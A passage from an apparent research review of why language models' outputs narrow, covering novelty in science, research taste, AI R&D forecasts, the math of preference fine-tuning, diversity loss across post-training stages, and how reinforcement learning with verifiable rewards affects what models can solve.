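Published science gives some support to the idea that discovery needs only a little novelty. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined 17.9 million papers from all fields. For each pair of journals, it counted how often papers cited both and compared this with the number expected by chance. It estimated that number by randomly swapping citations between papers while preserving how many each paper gave and received.

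A paper counted as highly conventional if its median journal pair was more common, relative to chance, than the median pair in half of all papers. It counted as having unusual combinations if the pair at its 10th percentile was rarer than chance would predict. The table gives the percentage of papers in each group that became "hits", meaning the 5% of papers with the most citations after eight years.

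| | Highly conventional | Less conventional |
|---|---|---|
| With unusual combinations | 9.11% | 5.33% |
| Without unusual combinations | 5.82% | 2.05% |

Papers had the most impact when they were more conventional than 85% to 95% of others. This is encouraging for a model that mostly gives typical answers, but variety still matters, because papers with unusual combinations were cited more at every level of conventionality. Papers by three or more authors contained such combinations more often than single-author papers (49.7% against 36.1%).

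Citations are also an imperfect measure of discovery. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers gain recognition late and are less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. *New and atypical combinations* tested the novelty measure on 230,854 physics articles and questions whether it captures novelty or mainly the mixing of disciplines.

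Mixing disciplines may be the easiest way for a language model to be original, because an idea can be typical in one field and new in another. In Wu and Hsieh's project, the agents' most useful proposals were standard methods from language and image processing that the company's ranking system had never used. People had spent about a month on a new design that improved the ranking score by 0.118 points, and the agents added 0.083 in about a week, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents still relied on a person to set goals and redirect them using what Wu and Hsieh call "intuition and taste".

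### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes it as an area where people still have an advantage. According to the essay, breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in AI consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic's staff, working with its models, already produce more ideas than they can pursue. If this is typical, generating more ideas would not speed up research.

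OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. People set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what the company's coding agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Both companies are describing their own research, most of which builds on established methods, so their accounts are weaker evidence about fields that need a new direction.

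Anthropic also tested its models' taste in choosing research steps. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour. It then showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models were getting better at avoiding poor choices, but good researchers still usually chose better.

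Forecasters disagree about how much AI progress depends on research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate coding and later surpass people at almost all intellectual work. According to a research note from the evaluation organisation METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the model's faster scenarios depend on full automation of coding and on superhuman research taste. METR's simpler model leaves out both assumptions, and its median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. Computing power could be the bottleneck instead. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a 900-fold increase in research labour. The report concludes that computing power for experiments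 would probably hold progress back.

Singer and Garzino Demo's objection to self-criticism also applies to the appeal to judgement, since the same training may have narrowed a model's judgement too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a study of literary translation in which models' revisions moved drafts towards the reviser's usual style instead of correcting their errors. The survey also finds that systems improve themselves most when they have a strong external check, such as a proof assistant, and least when they rely on their own assessment.

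Better checkers would solve only part of this problem, because someone must first choose what is worth checking. Experience could help a model learn to choose. A forum comment, *Research is exploration*, describes taste as something researchers build through experiments and gradually lose as their field moves into unfamiliar areas. On this view, a model cannot get lasting taste from old texts alone, but it could keep learning from new results. Anthropic's essay suggests that taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, but also that more data and computing power may never produce it.

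### Six disputed questions

The sceptical case and these two replies lead to different answers to six questions:

1. Does the narrowing come from next-word prediction itself or from preference fine-tuning?
2. Does reinforcement learning on checkable problems widen or narrow the range of problems that a model can solve?
3. Can sampling, prompting and training for diversity bring the lost variety back?
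4. Can search with an automatic checker make discoveries even when a model's proposals are narrow?
5. Do automated research agents keep producing different ideas as they run for longer and in greater numbers?
6. If their output stays narrow, how much should that change forecasts of rapid self-improvement in AI?

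## Where the narrowing comes from: next-word prediction or preference fine-tuning

If likelihood training worked perfectly, a base model's text would be exactly as varied as the text it learned from. Researchers have found that base models fall modestly short of this, which suggests that next-word prediction causes some narrowing. They have found a much larger loss of variety after tuning, which suggests that tuning causes more. But much of that later loss can occur before preference fine-tuning, when developers train the model on example answers.

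### Base models compared with their training text

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families whose training text is public. They took openings of three to five tokens from that text and compared the next two to four tokens in the original with what the models generated.

The training text usually supplies only one continuation for a given opening, so nobody can measure the entropy of continuations for each opening separately. Wu and Farnia instead estimated conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the continuation once the opening is known. They scored the similarity of every pair of samples, used these scores to compute an entropy for openings and continuations together, and subtracted the entropy of the openings alone. The table gives the results as effective numbers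 of distinguishable continuations.

| | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, unchanged probabilities | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, least likely tokens cut off | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, always the most likely token | 219 | 176 | 179 |

When sampled with unchanged probabilities, the models' output was 8% to 12% less varied than their training text. Always picking the most likely token increased the gap to 31% to 35%, so sampling settings can reduce variety more than likelihood training does. The smaller gap still shows that these models did not fully cover their training text. However, a few tokens show little about the range of a model's ideas, and the measure counts garbled web text as variety.

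A related test compares a model's average entropy on human text with its average prediction loss to check whether the model is more certain than its accuracy warrants. The two are equal if the model's probabilities match those of the text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that the entropy of Alibaba's Qwen3 was consistently lower than its loss, which indicates overconfidence. Qwen3 predicted the text about as well as the other models in the study, so a model can be overconfident without being a worse predictor.

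### Next-token training and planning

Next-word prediction might also be a poor way to learn how to make something new. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), using four small tasks in which a program can count new and valid outputs exactly. In the simplest task, Sibling Discovery, a hidden network links parents to their children. Each training example lists two children followed by the parent they share, and the model must produce new triplets of the same kind. The task imitates riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers," where the writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

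The second task, Triangle Discovery, asks for three points that all link to one another. In the other two, the model writes a scrambled list of links that must fit together into a circle or a line. Nagarajan and colleagues scored each model by

(different valid outputs that are not in the training examples) / (all outputs sampled)

The easy way to make a sibling triplet is to choose a parent and then two of its children, but next-token training makes this method hard to learn. When the model predicts the parent, the two correct children are already in its input, so it only needs to learn which parent is linked to both. Once it has learned this shortcut, it gets no further training signal for choosing a parent in advance, and it must instead learn which second child can follow each first child. With 10 parents that have 100 children each, the easy method requires learning about 1,000 parent-child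 links, while learning from pairs of children requires about 100,000 pairs.

Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with ordinary next-token training and with a multi-token objective, in which the model predicts the whole sequence without seeing the correct earlier tokens. Adding the multi-token objective raised the score on the two discovery tasks nearly fivefold. The models with next-token training failed mostly by repeating training examples. In much smaller models, the multi-token objective helped little or not at all. Diffusion models of that smaller size, which refine all the tokens of a text together over several steps, scored up to five times as high as models with next-token training.

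They also tried adding randomness at the input, which they call seed-conditioning. During training, each example starts with a meaningless random string. To get a new output, the program supplies a new random string and always picks the most likely token. The outputs still varied, and the scores matched or beat those from temperature sampling. Without a seed, Gemma produced almost nothing new and valid, even with temperature sampling.

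The researchers suggest that a seed may let the model settle on one plan at the start, whereas temperature sampling makes it consider many possible plans at every token. They call this speculative and say they do not understand why arbitrary strings help at all. The method also needs special training. In the smaller model, the method's advantage on the two discovery tasks depended on a common sampling setting that discards all but the 50 most likely tokens.

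These experiments show that next-token training needs a lot of data to learn this kind of planning, not that it can never learn it. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. In a first test on news summaries, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied at equal quality, and not on every dataset. In *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, Raghunathan goes further and calls standard next-token generation fundamentally short-sighted. The small tasks do not establish this for large models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that wrote down the punchline first would then face the easy version of the riddle task. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test this, but they doubt that writing out candidates is an efficient way to search a large space.

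### The formula for a tuned model

The effect of preference fine-tuning is easier to derive, because the standard objective has an exact solution. Let p(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, q(y) the tuned model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) puts both sums under one logarithm:

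J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution p*, and the objective becomes

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p*)

Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p*. The best tuned model is therefore

p*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Its probability for an answer is proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β). For two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

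p*(a) / p*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

Suppose the base model gives answers a and b equally often, and a scores 0.1 higher than b. If β is 0.1, the tuned model gives a about 2.7 times as often as b. If β is 0.01, it gives a about 22,000 times as often. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio is about 10⁴³.

However, if two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities under the formula stays the same as in the base model. Preference fine-tuning should then not change the relative probability of two equally good jokes.

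### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompt for recovering variety, argue that this balance shifts because raters prefer familiar-looking text. They cite psychological research showing that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily read text to be truer and better. In their model, the reward has two parts:

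r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality. The second part treats text that the base model finds likely as typical, and α measures how much raters favour it. Since exp(α log p(y) / β) is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β, the formula for the tuned model becomes

p*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is greater than 1, and common answers become more likely while rare ones become less likely. Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With an exponent of 5, the tuned model gives them about 92%, 7% and 1% of the time. This is the same as sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of 0.2. A perfect reward model would not prevent this narrowing, because it would reproduce the raters' preference exactly.

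To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They tested whether the answer with the higher log-probability per token, according to a base model, also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

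This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A likely answer may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for those reasons is not biased. Part of the measured α may therefore reflect real differences in quality.

The estimate of α also needs converting before it goes into the exponent, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted it to log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.57/200, or about 0.003. The exponent is then 1.03 if β is 0.1, but 3.85 if β is 0.001. Typicality bias could therefore have almost no effect or a large one, depending on the length of the answers, the scale of the rewards and the strength of the penalty.

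### Collapse without biased raters

The training target itself can have a single peak, so narrowing can occur even without biased raters. GX-Chen and colleagues presented a proof of this at the same 2026 conference, covering two common cases. When rewards differ and the penalty is weak, the exponential factor gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answers. When several good answers earn equal rewards but have very different base probabilities, training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. A correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer, however weak or strong the penalty is. This second case is the usual one in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns the same reward.

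The result depends on these conditions, however, and the formula also allows targets with several peaks. Two answers end up equally likely if

r(b) − r(a) = β [log p(a) − log p(b)]

In one example from the paper, a common answer gets a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one gets 1. Their log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, so the two are equally favoured when β, the strength of the penalty, is about 0.13. A stronger penalty favours the common answer, and a weaker one favours the rarer answer.

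GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to choose randomly between the numbers 1 and 2, with the same reward for either. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The formula does not fully explain this, because equal rewards should leave the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged. The training process probably added to the narrowing, for example by reinforcing whichever number happened to appear more often in early samples.

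In a more realistic test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real users and used a reward model to score its answers. The average number of distinct answers to creative prompts fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and to 3.88 with another, both within the margin of error. A single round of reward training therefore does not always cause a visible collapse in diversity.

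Other papers describe the KL penalty as a protection against narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising expected reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because the best solution keeps some probability on every answer that the starting model can give. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' result, since the two papers use different standards for collapse. Under the proof's standard, an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible, even though no one will ever sample it.

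### The size of the effect in released models

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended queries that people had put to chatbots. They compared answers that the same model gave to the same prompt, and in 79% of the sets they examined, the average embedding similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues got an average of 0.805 from newer models, but they dispute that such a score shows a lack of ideas.

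To measure similarity between models, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each query, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be 1 if each model's answers resembled only one another, and about 22 if similarity did not depend on which model wrote an answer. The models' answers therefore overlap, but the models are far from interchangeable.

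Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this matters for the study's main example, in which models keep comparing time to a river, because people have used that metaphor since antiquity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* includes a human comparison in 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.657 for answers from two different people. The gap appeared in every language, including when the researchers compared short sequences of characters instead of embeddings. This shows that a group loses variety if its members all consult one model instead of thinking separately. It does not show that a model is narrower than an individual, because one person answering twice might also repeat themselves.

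These studies measure how narrow the released models are but don't compare them with their base models, so they cannot show which stage of training caused the narrowness.

### Which stage loses the variety

Early studies that made this comparison attributed the loss of variety to different stages. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries less varied, and O'Mahony and colleagues traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Later studies linked less variety in stories to preference fine-tuning and less variety in reasoning to instruction tuning.

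Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, argue that this earlier work did not separate the training method from the training data. They studied Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a version from every stage. Three lines of models descend from the same base:

- Think models learned from 2.3 million worked answers, all written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference fine-tuning and RLVR followed.
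- Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their example answers came from a wider range of sources. Their instruction tuning started from the Think model that had completed its first stage.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The developers used direct preference optimisation for preference fine-tuning, which fits the model to the comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same target formula. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in embedding space. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

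| | Instruction tuning | Preference fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruction tuning caused the largest loss in both of the longer lines, although it uses the same likelihood objective as pretraining. This fits the theory, because a mode-covering objective covers only what its examples contain. If two models write all the examples, a model that matches the examples perfectly will be as narrow as those two. The Instruct result supports this explanation, since training on answers from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost.

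However, the table may understate the effect of reward training. Both models that wrote the Think examples had gone through reinforcement learning. If that training had narrowed them, Olmo learned the narrowness from their examples, at a stage that used no rewards.

Preference fine-tuning removed little variety from the Think models, but they had little left to lose, so the small loss does not show that the method is harmless. The Instruct models entered that stage with more variety, and it removed 23% of the original amount. On three mathematics and programming tasks, preference fine-tuning slightly increased the variety of the Think models.

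Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On a test of following exact formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of that loss came from removing wrong programs.

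RL-Zero may have stayed varied on a story-writing task only because its training had hardly changed how it wrote stories. It kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, with a language model as the judge. In the same test, the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons but kept less than 40% of its variety.

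Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models were narrow because they reasoned before answering. They inserted an empty reasoning section to make the models answer directly. Accuracy fell by as much as 32% on the harder tasks, but variety increased only slightly, and only on a few tasks. Since changing the format did not undo the narrowing, it must be in what the models have learned.

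These results come from one small model family, and the two longer lines are not independent, because one starts from the other. Karouzos and colleagues show that the loss varies with the data, but they did not change the data alone.

### Whether a prompt can still reach the other answers

A narrow default would do little harm if users could ask for something else and get it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, examined whether tuning also weakens a model's response to such requests. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side or the other, and tested them on questions left out of training.

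With instruction tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the neutral questions, including those on topics absent from training. As training continued, they became worse at giving the other side's answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Both effects also appeared with direct preference optimisation and with reinforcement learning from a reward model. With those two methods, the models became even worse at giving the other side's answer on request when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weaker.

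In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested view. Less often, it recognised the right answer but didn't choose it. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise which view an answer expressed. This restored much of their ability to follow requests for a particular view while mostly preserving the trained default.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, which they say does not represent the mixed training of commercial models. Their experiment concerns values, so it bears only indirectly on discovery. But if the same loss occurs with scientific approaches, asking a model to consider an unpopular hypothesis may not be enough, because the model may have become worse at identifying which research plan would follow from it. The experiment also supports Karouzos and colleagues' emphasis on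 data, since three different methods produced the same kind of loss when all the training examples favoured one side.

### Shared meaning and different form

Many of these measurements rely on embedding similarity, which may not capture what people mean by similar. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.606. For form, the correlation was only 0.140, too weak to distinguish from chance.

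Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, which covered meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. For each measure, they computed the average distance between two answers from one model (D_intra), between answers from two models to the same prompt (D_inter), and between random answers from the whole collection (D_random). They combined these into a score:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

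A score of 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as random answers. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, the highest of all the measures, and sentence matching scored 0.805. Shared word sequences scored 0.341, while opening phrases scored only 0.115 and closing phrases 0.101. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

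The score of 0.905 makes the models look more alike than they are, because most randomly paired responses answer unrelated prompts, as in the original *Artificial Hivemind* comparison. The underlying distance is 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, which is about 74% larger. Qiu and colleagues treat the score only as a way to rank the measures.

They also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Variety within a model changed clearly on 22 measures, and on 17 of those, newer models repeated themselves more. The distance between models changed clearly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. It fell by 10% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching. The rise in repetition is the more worrying trend for anyone who runs many copies of a single model. The growing distance between models is mildly encouraging for teams that combine several,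 but differences in opening phrases and vocabulary don't provide new hypotheses.

Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at matching stages of training. Much of each model's distinctive style appeared during instruction tuning. Preference fine-tuning then made the content of the two models more similar, reducing the average embedding distance between them from 0.252 to 0.172. RLVR reduced it only slightly more, to 0.164. In this comparison, sentence matching and shared wording showed the same pattern as the embeddings. Preference fine-tuning may therefore do more to make models resemble one another than its modest effect on the Think models would suggest. However, both pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar training data could explain part of the convergence.

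Karouzos and colleagues' main measure also reduces each answer to one embedding, so it has the weakness that Qiu and colleagues identify. Some of the 62% loss in the Think models could reflect a shared style, although differences in wording did not shrink overall. Karouzos and colleagues also used a separate model to test whether answers contradicted or followed from one another. By this test, variety also fell on most tasks, but by differing amounts, and the tuned models still wrote stories that differed logically.

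### A comparison that would apportion the blame

The evidence so far suggests that most of the narrowing happens after pretraining, much of it during instruction tuning on narrow examples. We can't yet reliably say how much each stage contributes, because base and tuned models are hard to compare fairly. A base model may ignore a request or write nonsense, which counts as variety in most measures. Qiu and colleagues gave their base models three sample answers to imitate, so they treated the results only as a reference point. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. This probably made the base model look less varied than it is in normal use, and the loss of variety from tuning look smaller.

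A better experiment would train several copies of one base model, varying the data and the method separately. Some copies would learn from answers written by thousands of people, and others from answers written by one or two tuned models. Half of each group would then go through preference fine-tuning. If variety fell mainly in the copies that learned from tuned models, the cause would be the example answers. If it fell mainly after preference fine-tuning, regardless of which answers the copies had learned from, the cause would be the reward objective or the raters.

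Researchers could use the tuned-model formula to test whether the narrowing comes from the objective or the raters. Among equally good answers of similar length, they could plot the log-probability after preference fine-tuning against the log-probability before it. The slope should be 1 without typicality bias and 1 + α/β with it, where α applies to whole answers. Researchers could then repeat the training with comparisons chosen so that raters preferred the more typical answer half the time. If the slope fell to 1, the bias was the cause, but if it stayed above 1, something else in the training process was favouring common answers.

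To measure how much of the narrowing comes from next-word prediction, researchers would need many people to answer the same prompts as the base model. The difference between the people's range of ideas and the model's is the most narrowing that pretraining could account for on those prompts. Training two base models that are identical except that one has a multi-token objective would show how much of that difference comes from predicting one token at a time.

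To measure effects on discovery, such an experiment should also track specific approaches that are unusual but known to work. Researchers could estimate how often the model proposes each one before and after every stage of training. This matters because average variety might hardly change even if the probability of one crucial approach fell from one in a thousand to one in a million.

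## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems widens or narrows what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with a program instead of human raters, so raters' preference for familiar text cannot narrow the model at this stage. Training can still narrow it, because only the correct answers that the model produces are reinforced. In most published tests, ordinary RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the model often loses some of its rarer solutions. Researchers disagree about how much of that loss is avoidable, and about whether longer or better-designed training can add solutions that the starting model would practically never find.

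### One training step and the exploration problem

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which handles each problem in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
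4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The need to find a solution by chance before training can reinforce it is called the exploration problem.

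If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer with probability (1 − p)⁸. The table compares this probability with the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no correct answer | Chance of success within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 92% | 92% |
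| 0.2% | 98% | 40% |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 0.03% |

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually solve it within a few hundred attempts, but about twelve in thirteen training groups will contain no correct solution to reinforce. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that such problems are most at risk of becoming unsolvable for the model. All problems share the model's parameters, so updates from easier problems can make the rare solution rarer before it ever appears in a group, although a group of failures does not itself reward a wrong approach.

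### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the dispute by comparing RLVR models with the base models they were trained from. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR version did. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

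A base model might reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although that test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good reasoning easier to sample but does not create new kinds of reasoning.

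Neither the trained model's lower entropy nor the lack of a KL penalty accounted for the gap. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it improved slightly but still trailed the base model. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which counts against the view that the penalty protects variety. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, raised the success rate at every number of attempts tested.

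These results come from small models and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RLVR would put the trained model ahead of the base model.

### Longer training

NVIDIA responded in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* summarises ProRL's claim that many more training steps can expand what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile this with the earlier result, proposing that training first concentrates on what already works, which may narrow the model, and explores more widely only if it continues long enough.

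*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that scores on programming contest problems dropped sharply when a run was simply extended. Resetting the optimiser's state and replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model fixed this. The penalty then pulls towards the partly trained model instead of the original one. Under the tuned-model formula, each such round multiplies by the reward factor again, so ten completed rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong. Resets therefore allow much larger changes, but each change still multiplies a probability from the base model.

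NVIDIA reports that ProRL also plateaued after thousands of steps, with gains shrinking and performance sometimes getting worse. Its next method, BroRL, addresses exploration directly by sampling more answers to each problem. If a solution turns up once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers contains it 0.8% of the time, compared with 40% for a group of 512.

### Gains and losses in the same run

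An overall pass@k score doesn't show how many problems a model gained and how many it lost. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared models question by question and found that training lost more solvable questions than it gained. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance but drew a more hopeful conclusion. In its run, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solved. A lower overall score therefore does not prove that the model learned nothing new.

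Some of this movement is probably due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of getting no correct answer in 256 attempts, so the problem can seem to enter or leave the solvable set even if the model hasn't changed.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model already solves some of the time. One success in a group of eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, and at that rate the model is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of contest problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3%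 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Under GRPO's group average, such problems would have produced no update. But these researchers describe giving wrong answers a reward of −1, which lets training make them less likely even when there is no correct answer to reinforce.

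Zhou looked for the losses among problems that a base model rarely solves. Over three GRPO runs on olympiad-style problems, Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@256 rose by one point, so the base model did not overtake the trained model there.

Zhou also sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate. The base model solved "boundary" problems in less than 10% of attempts but had a better than 40% chance of solving them at least once in 256 attempts. After training, pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points, and the model lost an average of 654 problems that the base model had solved. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of 201 losses across all difficulty levels. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same set of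 problems. That the losses are concentrated among rarely solved problems fits the exploration problem, but the size of the losses remains uncertain.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher because it finishes its answer before reaching a length limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from better reasoning in 20 released models, each paired with the reasoning model it started from. The calculation begins with

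pass@1 = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are right

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of the finished ones right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and still gets half of the finished ones right, for a score of 45%. All 15 points of the gain come from finishing more answers.

Yang divided the remaining change into reliability and reach. Reach covers problems that the trained model solved and the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, with every attempt finished. Yang subtracted the reverse cases, in which only the base model succeeded, because either model can miss a problem by bad luck.

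With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers accounted for 82% of the change. Sixteen of the models had bases that already finished at least 93% of their physics answers at the training length limit. All sixteen became more reliable, and the average gain from reliability was 3.2 points. The gain from reach averaged 0.3 points over the twenty models and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of the apparent wins.

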